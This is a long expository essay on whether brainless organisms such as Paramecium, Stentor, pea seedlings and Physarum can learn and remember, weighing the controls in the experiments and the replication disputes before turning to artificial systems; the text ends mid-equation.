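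Another control changes what the organism should learn. In experiments since 1911, *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, got faster at turning round in a narrow tube or escaping from it. One interpretation was that the cells had learned which movements brought relief from touching the walls. Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor* in 1994 with the exit at the top of the tube. The cells still swam downwards increasingly often, although this now took them away from the exit.

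### Gelber's wire

Paramecium eats bacteria, and in the early 1950s Beatrice Gelber, then a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University, asked whether it would learn to approach a wire that had repeatedly carried food. She first counted how many cells clung to a clean wire. During training she dipped the wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria for every third dip. When she tested the cells with a clean wire again, more clung to it than before, and more than in an untrained culture. In a second experiment, she trained other cells with a wire that never carried bacteria, and they showed no increase.

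The second experiment, a signal-alone control, rules out repeated exposure to the wire as the explanation. Neither experiment had a group that received the bacteria and the wire at separate times. Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked on Paramecium, based a 1957 criticism on this missing control. He argued that bacteria, perhaps through the carbon dioxide they release, make the cells more inclined to cling to any surface. He also argued that bacteria from the wire stayed in the water around it, so the cells were gathering at food. Samples he took after training contained many bacteria near the wire and far fewer further away.

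Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used concentrations of bacteria several orders of magnitude higher than hers. He had also put the bacteria into distilled water, without hungry cells to eat them. After training, a wire with food attracted more cells than food alone, so the wire seemed to contribute to the attraction. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. His evidence for the clinging explanation was weak. He had shown only that cells attached themselves to the bottom of the slide, without using a wire, and Gelber could not reproduce that result.

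A year later, Katz and Deterline obtained the same increase in clinging as Gelber, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial. They concluded that leftover bacteria had been attracting the cells. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that the stirring spread food everywhere, so the cells learned that the wire no longer predicted food. The psychologist James McConnell objected that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze immediately after being shaken.

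All three explanations predict that stirring will abolish the response, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The explanation that Gershman and colleagues prefer also requires Katz and Deterline's cells to have learned, in the short time between the stirring and the test, that the relation had changed. By contrast, the animals in Rescorla's experiments received many outcomes without the signal.

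Two of Gelber's later results support her case better. Trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. If leftover bacteria had been attracting them, darkness should have made little difference, unless it made the cells less active in general. She also found that the response lasted three hours when she spaced the training trials widely, but not when she crowded them together. Crowded trials should have left at least as many bacteria in the water. In later work she reported retention for up to 12 hours.

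Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning, which seems too strong without an unpaired control group. A better test would separate the cells from the fluid they were trained in. If the cells have learned, they should cling to a clean wire in fresh culture fluid, whereas if Jensen was right, even untrained cells should cling to it in fluid taken from a training dish.

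The critics won at the time, and most later reviews dismissed Gelber's work in a sentence or ignored it. Part of the disagreement was about what Paramecium could be capable of. Jensen thought it blundered onto food like an earthworm eating its way through soil, and that Gelber was applying ideas from animal psychology to a cell too simple for them. Another commentator, Kellogg, called the comparison unfortunate because earthworms can learn. Gershman told The Scientist that some Paramecium biologists still dislike the idea of learning in single cells.

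Two decades later, *Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) provided better-controlled evidence from cells of a related species, tested one at a time. The signal was a vibration from a loudspeaker, and the outcome was an electric shock that made the cell jerk backwards and spin. At first the vibration did not produce this reaction, but after repeated pairings the cells increasingly reacted this way before the shock arrived. Control cells received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals but never together, and showed no sustained increase. If the shocks had simply made the cells more reactive in general or changed the chemistry of the water, the controls should have shown a sustained increase too.

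Hennessey and colleagues also ran Rescorla's random control, which eliminated the learning, and found that the learning was retained for up to 24 hours. This is stronger evidence than Gelber's that a single cell can be conditioned. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, so it would be unwise to rely on this experiment alone.

### Weak taps and strong taps

In 2026, Gershman's laboratory at Harvard posted a bioRxiv preprint reporting conditioning in *Stentor coeruleus*. The experiment used the same contraction response as studies of habituation. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*, a Russian news report, describes the procedure. The researchers first gave dishes of a few dozen cells 60 strong taps, 45 seconds apart, and fewer and fewer cells contracted. These taps were presumably milder than the hard ones to which Stentor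 does not habituate.

The researchers then paired a weak tap, to which few cells normally respond, with a strong tap one second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to stretch out again after contracting. They counted the cells that contracted at the weak tap, before the strong one arrived. This number rose and then fell over the first ten pairs.

The researchers attribute the rise to conditioning, in which the weak tap comes to predict the strong one. They attribute the fall to habituation, which happens at the same time because the cells are tapped repeatedly. Early in training, conditioning increases the response faster than habituation reduces it. Later, conditioning adds little more, so habituation lowers the response. Pavlov's dogs had no comparable reason to stop salivating, because food kept its value from one trial to the next.

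The main control was a series of weak taps without strong ones. Gershman, quoted in Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, says that the rise and fall did not occur in this case. This rules out repeated weak taps alone as the cause of the response, but not sensitisation, because the control cells never received the strong taps that might have sensitised them.

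A small model shows how serious this is. Suppose that a cell stores two numbers, both starting at zero. Sensitisation, $s$, builds up quickly after strong taps, and habituation, $h$, builds up slowly. After each pair of taps,

$$s \rightarrow 0.5s + 0.5, \qquad h \rightarrow 0.9h + 0.1$$

and the probability that the cell contracts at the next weak tap is

$$p = 0.2\,(1 + 2s)(1 - h)$$

For weak taps alone, $s$ stays at zero while $h$ changes as before. The results are as follows:

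| Trial | Weak tap followed by a strong tap | Weak tap alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The response to the weak tap rises and then falls when strong taps are present, and only falls when they are absent. Yet the cell has stored nothing about the relation between the two taps. Moving the strong tap to the middle of the 45-second gap would not change any number in the table, because neither rule depends on when the strong tap comes. An unpaired group, in which the strong tap comes at some other point in the cycle, would therefore distinguish this explanation from conditioning. If Stentor has learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one, the rise should disappear in that group.

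Neither Naked Science nor Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* mentions an unpaired group or a reversed-order group. The reversed order would be awkward in Stentor because a cell that has just contracted at a strong tap cannot contract again a second later. The researchers could still train cells in that order and then test them with the weak tap alone.

The researchers varied the timing, and according to Naked Science, the effect was smaller when the interval between taps was too long or when the taps came too quickly for the cells to recover. How to interpret the result for long intervals depends on which interval they lengthened. If they lengthened the gap within each pair but kept the 45-second cycle, each strong tap came closer to the next weak one. Sensitisation would then have had less time to fade and should have made the rise larger, so a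 smaller rise would be good evidence for conditioning. If they lengthened the whole cycle, sensitisation would have had more time to fade, so a smaller rise would be consistent with both conditioning and sensitisation.

Gershman told Refractor that the results surprised him because no one had found associative learning in this species before. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when these reports appeared. Given the controls the reports describe, conditioning is a reasonable interpretation of the Stentor data, but sensitisation remains a plausible alternative.

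### Fans, lights and peas

Plants pose a different difficulty because they respond by growing, and an experiment may record only one response from each. Gagliano and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by association in plants*, grew pea seedlings in the dark at the bottom of Y-shaped tubes. Peas grow towards light, so light was the outcome. The signal was a breeze from a small fan, which had not affected the direction of growth in a pilot test.

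The seedlings had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session the fan ran alone for an hour, then the light came on for an hour, with the fan still running for the first 30 minutes. The light moved between the two arms from session to session. The fan was always on the same arm as the light for some plants, and always on the opposite arm for others. On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, the lights stayed off. Control plants received no fan either, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last been. For the other plants, the researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the other arm, and about two-thirds of these plants grew into that arm.

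Plants that had learned that light comes from the fan's side should grow towards the fan, and plants that had learned that it comes from the opposite side should grow away from it. Using two trained groups was clever because neither a simple attraction to moving air nor a simple avoidance of it can explain both responses.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and stricter scoring. In the original study, the two experimenters did the scoring themselves. Markel put the plants in random order, removed the fans and lights, and left the room while someone with no other part in the experiment judged them. A plant counted only if it had grown more than 5 millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other. The main comparisons were as follows:

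| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm: plants tested with the fan / without it | 13 / 10 | 61 / 60 |
| Probability of so large a difference by chance | 0.0027 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms: plants tested with the fan / without it | 13 / 9 | 42 / 40 |
| Probability of so large a difference by chance | 0.0017 | 0.387 |
| Growth of plants tested without the fan | All towards the last light | Slight tendency towards the last light |

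The Gagliano column in the table covers only the plants from her team's first experiment. A second experiment added 28 plants to the same-arm comparison. The probabilities reported for the first experiment correspond to 8 of 13 plants in one group and 9 of 13 in the other growing where the fan predicted light. If the plants had grown into either arm at random, a split at least as uneven as this combined 17 out of 26 would occur about one time in six. The statistical strength of the result therefore came mostly from the controls, all of which grew towards where the light had last been.

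This leaves room for an explanation without learning, which Markel calls fan-induced amnesia. If the fan only disturbed the plants' growth towards the last light, they would grow into an arm at random. Both trained groups would then differ sharply from the controls, as Gagliano and colleagues found. To check this, Markel exposed some plants to the moving light without a fan and introduced the fan only on the test day. Which side the fan was on made no significant difference. An unpaired group, given as much fan and light as the trained plants but with no fixed relation between the fan and the light, would be a better test because it would also include any effect of three days of wind.

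Markel's experiment has a serious problem too, because his untrained plants, which had been exposed only to the moving light, did not grow towards its last position significantly more often than chance. Of the groups tested without a fan, only one showed a significant tendency to do so, and it was weak. The check for fan-induced amnesia is therefore uninformative, since there was little growth towards the light for a fan to disturb. A conditioning experiment also needs an outcome that reliably produces a response, as food did in Pavlov's dogs. Markel did not repeat the original pilot with a stationary light, so the weak response could be due to either his lighting or the difficulty of tracking a moving light.

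He used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and he says Gagliano did not reply when he asked which lamps she had used. About 40% of his plants grew too fast or too slowly to be counted. But if two-thirds of his fan-tested plants had grown away from the last light, as in the original study, groups of 40 to 60 would probably have been large enough to show it.

Gagliano and colleagues responded in eLife later in 2020, welcoming the attempt but arguing that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel replied that the differences between the two set-ups could not account for the failure. Neither side added a joint experiment with the same peas and lamps, an unpaired group and blind scoring, which was the obvious next step. For now, the original finding lacks independent support, and the failed replication is better evidence that the effect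 is fragile than that peas cannot learn.

### Animals without a brain, and animals that fail

Even in animals, failure to learn in one experiment is weak evidence of inability to learn. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports an attempt to revive a famous line of research, to which McConnell had contributed, in which flatworms, which have a small brain, seemed to learn that light predicts a shock. The researchers tried the historical pairing and then chose stimuli that should suit the animals better, such as dim ultraviolet light, which flatworms detect across their whole bodies. In 18 worms of the species used historically, responses to the ultraviolet signal fell slightly on average over five blocks of training, but the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

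A brain is not necessary either, at least for a related kind of learning called operant conditioning. *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* defines this as an animal associating its own behaviour with an outcome, such as pressing a lever with receiving food. In *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*, Bielecki and colleagues (2023) studied a jellyfish that hunts among mangrove roots and has to avoid bumping into them. They put the animals in a round tank with faint grey bars on the wall, which could look like distant roots to a jellyfish. The animals collided with the wall at first, but within about seven and a half minutes they kept roughly 50% further away from it and hit it half as often.

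The researchers then looked for the part of the animal that learned. Four small sensory structures, each with eyes and about a thousand neurons, set the rhythm of a box jellyfish's swimming. An isolated structure did not respond to faint moving bars at first. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses that imitated a collision, it responded with the signals that make the animal turn. This second experiment resembles Pavlov's procedure more closely, because the structure could not move away from anything. Although a jellyfish has no brain, one of its local groups of neurons can apparently learn without the rest of the animal.

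### Physarum and the expected cold spell

Anticipation can also depend on time, without a separate signal. Saigusa and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae anticipate periodic events*, let Physarum creep along a narrow lane in warm, moist air, which it prefers. They exposed it to three short spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. The air then stayed warm and moist, but many of the plasmodia still slowed down when a fourth spell would have come.

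This slowing faded after a few intervals without cold air. A single new cold spell could make the organism slow again one interval later. It had apparently retained something about the interval while behaving normally.

Saigusa and colleagues did not suppose that Physarum counts minutes. They proposed that the cell contains many chemical or mechanical oscillators with different natural rhythms, and that the cold spells bring some of these into step. A simplified version makes the idea clear. Imagine a set of swings, each with its own period $T$, and give every swing an equal push at each cold spell. If the spells are $\tau$ minutes apart, the size of a swing's movement after three pushes is

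$$A(T) = \left|\,1 + e^{2\pi i \tau/T} + e^{4\pi i \tau/T}\,\right|$$

Each of the three terms represents one push, and its exponent accounts for when in the swing's cycle that push arrives. With cold spells an hour apart, a swing with a 60-minute period receives every push at the same point in its cycle, so the pushes add up to a movement of 3. For a swing with a period of 45 or 90 minutes the pushes cancel completely, and one with a period of 80 minutes ends at 1. An hour after the last push, the 60-minute swings peak together. If the organism slows down at such peaks, it will slow at the right time for a fourth cold spell, although no part of it has predicted anything. If the oscillators also influence each other, as they might in a cell whose contents flow back and forth, they can stay in step for longer.

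Physarum may still have learned something. Its behaviour changed because of a regularity in its environment, which satisfies De Houwer's definition of learning, and for a while its internal state carried information about the interval. The narrower rival claim is that the organism synchronised with a rhythm and did not learn a relation between events that it could use in other circumstances.

A different experiment could separate the two. A harmless signal, such as a brief change in the air, would always be followed by cold 40 minutes later, but the gaps between pairs would be irregular, so there would be no overall rhythm to synchronize oscillators. If Physarum came to slow down 40 minutes after the signal alone, but did not do so after unpaired training, it would have learned the relation between the signal and the cold.

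If the oscillator account is right, anticipation should fail at intervals for which the cell has no suitable oscillator. In the simplified version, a swing with a period of 30 minutes also ends with a movement of 3 after hourly pushes, so a cell with strong oscillators of that period should also slow down halfway through the hour. The revival by a single cold spell is harder to explain with this version, because one push moves every swing equally, regardless of the earlier interval. The model would need some lasting change in the oscillators that match the training, and that change would itself be a memory trace.

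## Memory: where the trace is stored and which system it belongs to

A memory trace is the physical change through which a past event affects later behaviour, such as a lasting change in Physarum's oscillators. But a lasting change is not enough for memory, since nobody thinks that a car remembers the collision that dented its door.

### What the dented car lacks

A criterion for memory might exclude the dent by requiring that the trace carry information about the event, that the system use the trace to guide its behaviour, or that the system be able to lose or overwrite the trace.

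Requiring the trace to carry information doesn't help much, because the position and depth of the dent show where something hit the door and how hard. Requiring that the trace can disappear doesn't exclude the dent either, since a mechanic can hammer it out. It does help separate memory from permanent damage, and some kinds of memory depend on fading. According to Technology Networks, for example, Eckert and colleagues thought habituation in their computer models required one memory to fade rapidly. But a trace that lasts for life can still be a memory, so loss can't be a condition for memory in general.

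The dent does not meet the condition that the system use the trace, because the car drives as it did before. But an effect on behaviour is not enough. A collision that bends the steering makes the car pull to the left, which has nothing to do with how the car responds to collisions. A stricter condition is that the trace must change how the system responds to whatever the trace carries information about, as when a trace left by quinine changes the response to quinine.

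A wet sponge meets even this condition. It absorbs less water because it has already absorbed some, and it regains its capacity as it dries. Calling this memory seems odd, because the stored water only takes up room and nothing in the sponge responds to it. Some of Physarum's candidate traces raise the same doubt.

*ELM-CLAIM* (2026), a framework for grading claims about engineered materials that contain living cells, sets a more practical standard. A material counts as "memory-like" only if a change in its state outlasts the stimulus and alters its behaviour after an interval without stimulation. Researchers must specify the interval and name a measurable state variable. Habituation alone ranks one level lower, as adaptation, because it need not survive a long gap. The sponge would still pass, but naming the variable allows a better test. Researchers can remove the supposed trace from a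 trained organism, which should erase the memory, or put it into an untrained one, which should create it.

### Salt inside Physarum

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, propose that Physarum stores the repellent itself. They cut 20 large plasmodia in half and, for six days, fed one half of each on salted oat gel and the other on plain oat gel. Pieces of the trained halves then crossed a salty bridge about as readily as a plain one, while pieces of the untrained halves still avoided the salt. The trained plasmodia contained about ten times as much sodium as the controls, and those with more sodium avoided salt less. Over three days on plain gel, the trained plasmodia lost most of the extra sodium. In earlier work, trained plasmodia had regained their aversion to salt after two or three days without it.

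A plasmodium that dries out slowly loses half its protein and becomes a sclerotium, a dormant mass of tiny spherules. Boussard and colleagues revived sclerotia after a month. Within a day, 94 of 100 pieces from trained plasmodia had crossed a salty bridge to food, compared with 54 of 98 from untrained ones. The trained sclerotia still contained extra sodium. Some trained plasmodia had lost part of their sodium to the salt-free paper they dried on, but they too remained partly habituated. Boussard and colleagues conclude that either a little sodium is enough to preserve the memory or something else helps to store it.

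They also tried to create the memory directly. They placed a droplet of salt water on each plasmodium in an untrained group, which absorbed it within two hours, and gave others plain water. In a salty arena, both groups were equally slow to start exploring, but the salt-treated plasmodia then spread faster. The treatment reproduced only part of the effect of training. The droplet also exposed the cell's surface to salt for two hours, which may have acted as a short training session, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of stored salt from the effect of experiencing salt. Injecting salt into the cell would avoid this problem.

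The comparison with a sponge is reasonable, because salty surroundings draw water out of a cell, and a cell that already contains more salt should lose less. Trained plasmodia may therefore avoid salt less because it harms them less. When Boussard and colleagues revived sclerotia after a year, 149 of 288 trained ones survived, compared with 43 of 267 untrained ones, a difference they connect with resistance to stress from water loss. They also suggest that sodium inside the cell may offset the electrical disturbance that outside sodium causes at the membrane, which would be another direct physical effect. Experimenters could test the water-loss explanation by loading plasmodia with a different dissolved substance that holds water equally well. If this reduced their aversion to salt just as much, the sodium would not be acting as a record of past salt.

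The amount of sodium may matter too. Reid describes a later study by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues in which plasmodia repeatedly exposed to salt avoided it more, which looks like sensitisation. They suggest that their plasmodia, which were exposed repeatedly instead of continuously, had accumulated more salt. If so, stored sodium can make Physarum either more or less tolerant of salt, and knowing that a plasmodium contains extra sodium is not enough to predict its response.

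### Fusing plasmodia and cutting their tubes

Plasmodia from the same culture can fuse, which gives researchers another way to move a trace. Vogel and Dussutour (2016) placed plasmodia habituated to salt next to untrained ones and let them fuse. According to Boussard and colleagues, the habituation spread to the untrained side in under three hours, but only if the contents of the two cells mixed. The protrusions that crossed the salty bridge were as likely to come from the untrained side as from the trained one.

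Vogel and Dussutour described this as one slime mould acquiring a learned behaviour from another. Reid objects that after fusion there is only one slime mould, so none has acquired a behaviour from another. He is right about the wording, but the experiment still helps to locate the trace. Material that had never been exposed to salt now behaved as if it had, so at least part of the trace can flow through the cell. Sodium can flow this way, but so can proteins or other molecules the cell might produce during training.

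The trace may also be stored in the tubes that carry this flow. Kramar and Alim (2021) found that tubes near food widen, while those further away or pointing in other directions shrink. The pattern of widths then records where the food was, and Reid says that a new source of food in the same direction can reactivate this pattern. He compares the widening of tubes to memorising and the withdrawal of others to forgetting. A flood can similarly widen a river channel, which then carries more water in the next flood. But Physarum's tubes widen because the cell responds to food, and the wider tubes help it reach more food.

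In *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023) tested whether the tubes also store habituation. Over four days of crossing quinine bridges, plasmodia spread more widely on the bridges, and the networks they formed on the food afterwards changed from branching trees to meshes. On the fifth day, the researchers left some of these networks intact, cut others in a Y shape and let the wounds heal, and rotated the rest by 90 or 180 degrees before the next crossing. Plasmodia with cut or rotated networks spread less on the quinine and crossed it more slowly than those with intact ones. Cutting had little effect on the spread of plasmodia trained on plain bridges.

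Cutting the tubes doesn't remove the quinine a plasmodium has absorbed, so Yoneoka and Takamatsu argue that the absorbed chemical can't be the whole trace. They suggest that it changes the cell's internal state and that the network turns this change into behaviour. However, the plasmodia that tolerated cutting were crossing plain bridges. A recently injured plasmodium might cope well with plain agar and badly with quinine, whether or not it had learned anything. To rule this out, the researchers would need to cut untrained plasmodia and then test them on quinine. Injury explains the effect of rotation less well, but so does the mesh, because its tubes run in several directions and it should work about as well when turned. Some of the differences the researchers mark are also statistically weak, with a significance threshold of 0.1.

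The mesh may be a by-product of the training. Plasmodia that had crossed quinine often broke their connection with the old food block, and an isolated plasmodium on food tends to form a mesh anyway. Yoneoka and Takamatsu found that meshes pulsed faster than trees, which might help push the cell across the bridge, but found no direct correlation between pulse rate and crossing.

The dormancy experiment is better evidence against storage in the tubes, at least for salt. A pattern of tubes is unlikely to survive when a plasmodium dries into spherules and revives a month later, but the habituation did. The fusion experiment also supports storage in something that flows. Quinine may leave a different kind of trace from salt, and the location of food may leave a third, so these results need not all involve the same store.

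### Stentor's receptors and its daughter cells

In animals, long-term memory often requires new proteins. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) expected the same of *Stentor*. They used two drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, to block protein synthesis in cells that they tapped repeatedly. The cells habituated faster than usual and stayed habituated longer.

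Rajan and colleagues conclude that Stentor needs new proteins to forget. They think that taps inactivate touch receptors spread across the cell's surface, and that the cell has to make new proteins before its response can recover. A small example shows how one change could explain both effects of the drugs. Suppose each tap switches off 20% of the working receptors, and between taps the cell replaces 10% of those that are off. If $a$ is the fraction that work just before a tap, the fraction before the next one is

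$$0.8a + 0.1(1 - 0.8a) = 0.72a + 0.1$$

Starting from 1, $a$ falls to 0.53 by the fifth tap and levels off at about 0.36. If a drug stops the replacement, $a$ becomes $0.8a$ after each tap, so it falls to 0.41 by the fifth tap and continues towards zero. Because its receptors aren't replaced, the treated cell habituates faster and stays habituated after the taps end.

Poisoned cells might also contract less and recover slowly. Poisoning is a less likely explanation if treated cells still contract normally at the first tap and habituated ones still respond to a hard tap. Other treatments had effects that general weakness can't easily explain. KN-93, a drug that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII, made Stentor habituate more slowly and less completely, so the treated cells kept contracting for longer.

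CaMKII is an enzyme that animal neurons use when they learn. It responds to calcium by attaching phosphate groups to proteins, a process called phosphorylation. In UCSF's account of the research, calcium enters the cell at each jolt and triggers CaMKII, which modifies proteins and makes the cell less responsive. The experiments support a role for calcium and phosphorylation, but they don't establish each step of this sequence. KN-93, which inhibits CaMKII, also blocks some calcium channels, so its effect can't be attributed to CaMKII alone. Inhibiting the enzymes that add phosphate groups impaired learning, but so did inhibiting the enzymes that remove them. If memory were just an accumulation of phosphate groups, preventing their removal should have strengthened it.

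Calcium's role is also complicated. More calcium in the water improved learning, but according to Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, so did reducing one calcium-binding protein. The senior author, Wallace Marshall, told UCSF that biologists had long assumed a cell forms a memory by making a molecule and forgets by losing it, but that Stentor seems to work differently. It is still unclear how the cell stores the change.

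Rajan et al. noted in an earlier paper that *Spirostomum*, another single-celled organism, can habituate without its nucleus. A cell without a nucleus can't switch on genes, so habituation can't always depend on new gene activity. However, if the trace in *Stentor* is an inactivated receptor, it is as hard to separate from sensory adaptation as a loss of quinine receptors would be in *Physarum*. *Stentor* also habituates faster in a second series of taps, which suggests a slower trace that receptor inactivation alone may not explain.

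When a habituated Stentor divides, its daughter cells can remain habituated. This fits a trace spread over the cell's surface, since each daughter would inherit some of the modified receptors. A cell can therefore carry a trace of taps it never received. If memories belong only to the individual that had the experience, the daughter does not remember the taps, even if it behaves exactly like its parent. For most experimental purposes, it is more useful to say that the daughter has inherited a memory trace and to specify which cell's past the trace comes from.

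### Spaced pulses in human cells

People usually remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they do it all at once. Gelber reported a similar advantage for spaced training in Paramecium. Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) found that spaced pulses of a chemical left a stronger trace in human cells grown in a dish than pulses given without gaps.

In the experiment, as The Scientist describes it, the researchers used cells from a kidney line and from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells. Pulses of two chemicals, forskolin and a phorbol ester, stimulated the enzymes PKA and PKC, which change gene activity in response to outside signals. The cells carried an added gene for luciferase, a light-producing enzyme, controlled by a DNA element that takes part in the response to these signals. The light lasted longer after several spaced pulses than after a single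 pulse. The kidney cells matter more for the claim that non-neural cells can respond this way.

The light depends on the cells' past and fades with time, so it meets the conditions of information and loss. Whether the cells use the trace is less clear, since they produce light only because researchers gave them the gene for it. The same kind of DNA element also controls some of the cells' own genes, so the trace could well affect what they do. Giving all the cells one more pulse later and comparing their responses would test this more directly. *Cellular forgetting, desensitisation, stress and ageing in signalling networks* (2024) applies this standard when it counts a faster, larger or more sensitive response to a second signal as molecular memory, and it lists examples from yeast, plant cells and mouse immune cells. Kukushkin and colleagues have shown that the timing of signals affects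 how strong a trace a non-neural cell retains, but not that the cell has learned to do something.

### The slime trail

Physarum leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and generally avoids slime when it meets it again. In 2012, Reid, Latty and colleagues tested whether this trail works as an external memory, a trace that a system leaves in its surroundings and later responds to. They placed a U-shaped barrier between a plasmodium and a source of sugar. The smell of the sugar drew the plasmodium into this trap, and to get out it had to stop searching the same dead end. In some dishes, they covered all the agar with slime beforehand, so the plasmodium could not distinguish its own trail from the background. Reid says that plasmodia navigated dramatically more efficiently when they could use the trail. They did not need it in simple environments without a trap, which makes it less likely that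 the coating merely slowed them down.

The slime trail marks only where a plasmodium has been, not how to get out of a maze. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues found that the trail helped in open mazes with obstacles and in simple labyrinths with two decision points, but not in complex labyrinths with three decision points and long dead ends. A plasmodium that took a wrong turn in a complex labyrinth had to go back over its own slime, and its avoidance of slime slowed it down. A strong enough food signal can override this avoidance.

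Sims and Kiverstein, whose argument Reid reports, regard the trail as part of Physarum's cognition. The organism makes the trail, which stores where it has been and steers it away from those places. If a network of proteins inside the cell did the same job, most biologists would be willing to call it memory, and it seems arbitrary to withhold the word because the storage is a few millimetres outside the membrane. The trail can also meet all three conditions from the dented car example, since it becomes useless when there is fresh slime everywhere.

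The case against counting the trail as memory is that Physarum responds to other trails too. It avoids slime from plasmodia of the same culture, unless they were well fed, in which case it is attracted to the area. It also avoids the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, unless the only alternative is ground marked by its own species. Avoiding another organism's slime is a response to present surroundings and would not normally be called remembering. If Physarum avoids its own slime through the same response, it needs no memory for that either. Proponents can answer that a diary helps its owner remember even though other people can read it. But the owner usually knows who wrote the diary, and there is no evidence that Physarum can tell its own trail from that of a genetically identical neighbour.

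Probability gives a more precise version of the objection. Let $m$ be the plasmodium's next move, $s$ what it senses around it now, including slime, and $h$ the places it has visited. If

$$P(m \mid s, h) = P(m \mid s)$$

then its history makes no difference once its present surroundings are known. The past affects its movements only through the slime. If two plasmodia with different histories behave differently in identical surroundings, at least one of them carries a relevant trace inside. Researchers can test this by removing or swapping the trail:

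| Manipulation | Expected if the information is in the trail | Expected if the information is in the plasmodium |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trail | It searches the same ground again | It still avoids ground it has searched |
| Put a newcomer on the trail | The newcomer avoids the marked ground | The newcomer searches everywhere |
| Rotate the trail beneath the plasmodium | It avoids the places that are now marked | It avoids the places it visited |

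Existing experiments include versions of the first two manipulations. Coating the dish in slime makes the trail useless, much as removing it would, and makes escape harder. Plasmodia also avoid ground that others from the same culture have marked. Both results indicate that the information is in the trail. Rotating the trail would be especially useful because the plasmodium would keep both its trail and its own history, but the two would point to different places.

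These experiments can show where the information is, but not how widely to draw the boundary of the organism. Attributing the memory to the plasmodium and the marked ground together works best for making predictions. A plasmodium moved to a clean dish takes its absorbed salt with it but leaves behind the record of where it has searched. The same test applies to notes that several language-model agents share. The memory was in the notes if deleting them changes the system's behavior and replacing the agents does not.

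## Learning in artificial systems without a central controller

Biologists mostly have to infer what has changed inside Physarum or Stentor when it starts to respond differently. Engineers usually know what has changed inside a system they built, so artificial systems are good for checking whether a test for learning gives the right result.

### A crystal that responds less each time

One of the simplest artificial systems reported to learn without a central controller is a thin film of samarium nickelate, a perovskite crystal of samarium, nickel and oxygen. *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* (Zuo, Panda and colleagues, 2017) reports that the film's electrical response to hydrogen habituates.

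They kept the film at 50°C and alternated 30 minutes of dilute hydrogen with 10 minutes of air. Platinum strips on the surface split the hydrogen into protons and electrons, which entered the crystal. The extra electrons became stuck around nickel atoms, and the film conducted less. In air, some of the hydrogen escaped and the conductance partly recovered. Each exposure to hydrogen changed the conductance less than the one before.

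The film clearly shows a response decrement, but spontaneous recovery, the other necessary hallmark of habituation, is doubtful. Smart and colleagues point out that the film does not recover within the time of an experiment unless someone changes its surroundings. Zuo and colleagues had diluted their hydrogen with argon, so withholding only the stimulus would have left the film in pure argon. Instead, they used air to remove the hydrogen. They also started each exposure before the film had returned to its original state, and their main text describes no exposure after a long rest and no test of stimulus specificity or dishabituation. Other materials recover more readily. In a device that Smart and colleagues attribute to Mondal and co-workers, the resistance returned to its starting level once electrical stimulation stopped.

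Even if air counts as rest, the decline has a simple explanation. If each exposure fills half of the empty sites in the crystal and each spell of air empties a fifth of the full ones, hydrogen enters 50% of all sites at the first exposure, 30% at the second and 22% at the third, levelling off at about 17%. This is the one-number system that habituates, where the number is the share of full sites.

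Whether the film is a false positive depends on the definition of learning. If learning is any change in behaviour caused by repeated experience, the film learns. But the usual definition of habituation excludes fatigue and sensory adaptation, and a film that takes up less hydrogen because it already holds some is closer to these. By that definition, the film is a false positive for any test based only on a declining response.

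Zuo and colleagues also taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, but in a computer simulation that did not use the film itself. They based the learning rule, in which connections gradually weaken, on the film's changing conductance. They trained nine simulated neurons on the digits 0, 1 and 2 in turn. The patterns for different digits merged under a standard rule, but under the new rule the neurons lost the pattern for 0 to make room for the 2 and kept the 1.

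A response can also decline without showing the other hallmarks of habituation. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) reports habituation in simulated populations, but only when the stimulus exceeded about 80% of the population's size. Above that level, stronger stimuli mostly produced stronger habituation, whereas in animals weaker stimuli usually produce a faster or deeper decline.

### Genetic circuits that exist only in simulation

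Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, designed genetic circuits that would give the bacterium *Escherichia coli* habituation, sensitisation and an advantage for spaced stimuli. They only simulated the circuits, but they chose well-studied genes and proteins so that others could build them.

In the habituation circuit, the stimulus is a signalling molecule that enters the cell and binds to a receptor protein. The bound receptor switches on two genes. One produces a fluorescent protein, whose glow is the response, and the other produces a repressor that blocks the gene for the fluorescent protein. The cell breaks down the fluorescent protein quickly, but the repressor lasts and builds up from one pulse of the stimulus to the next. If $S$ is the strength of the switching signal, $I$ the amount of repressor and $G$ the amount of fluorescent protein, then

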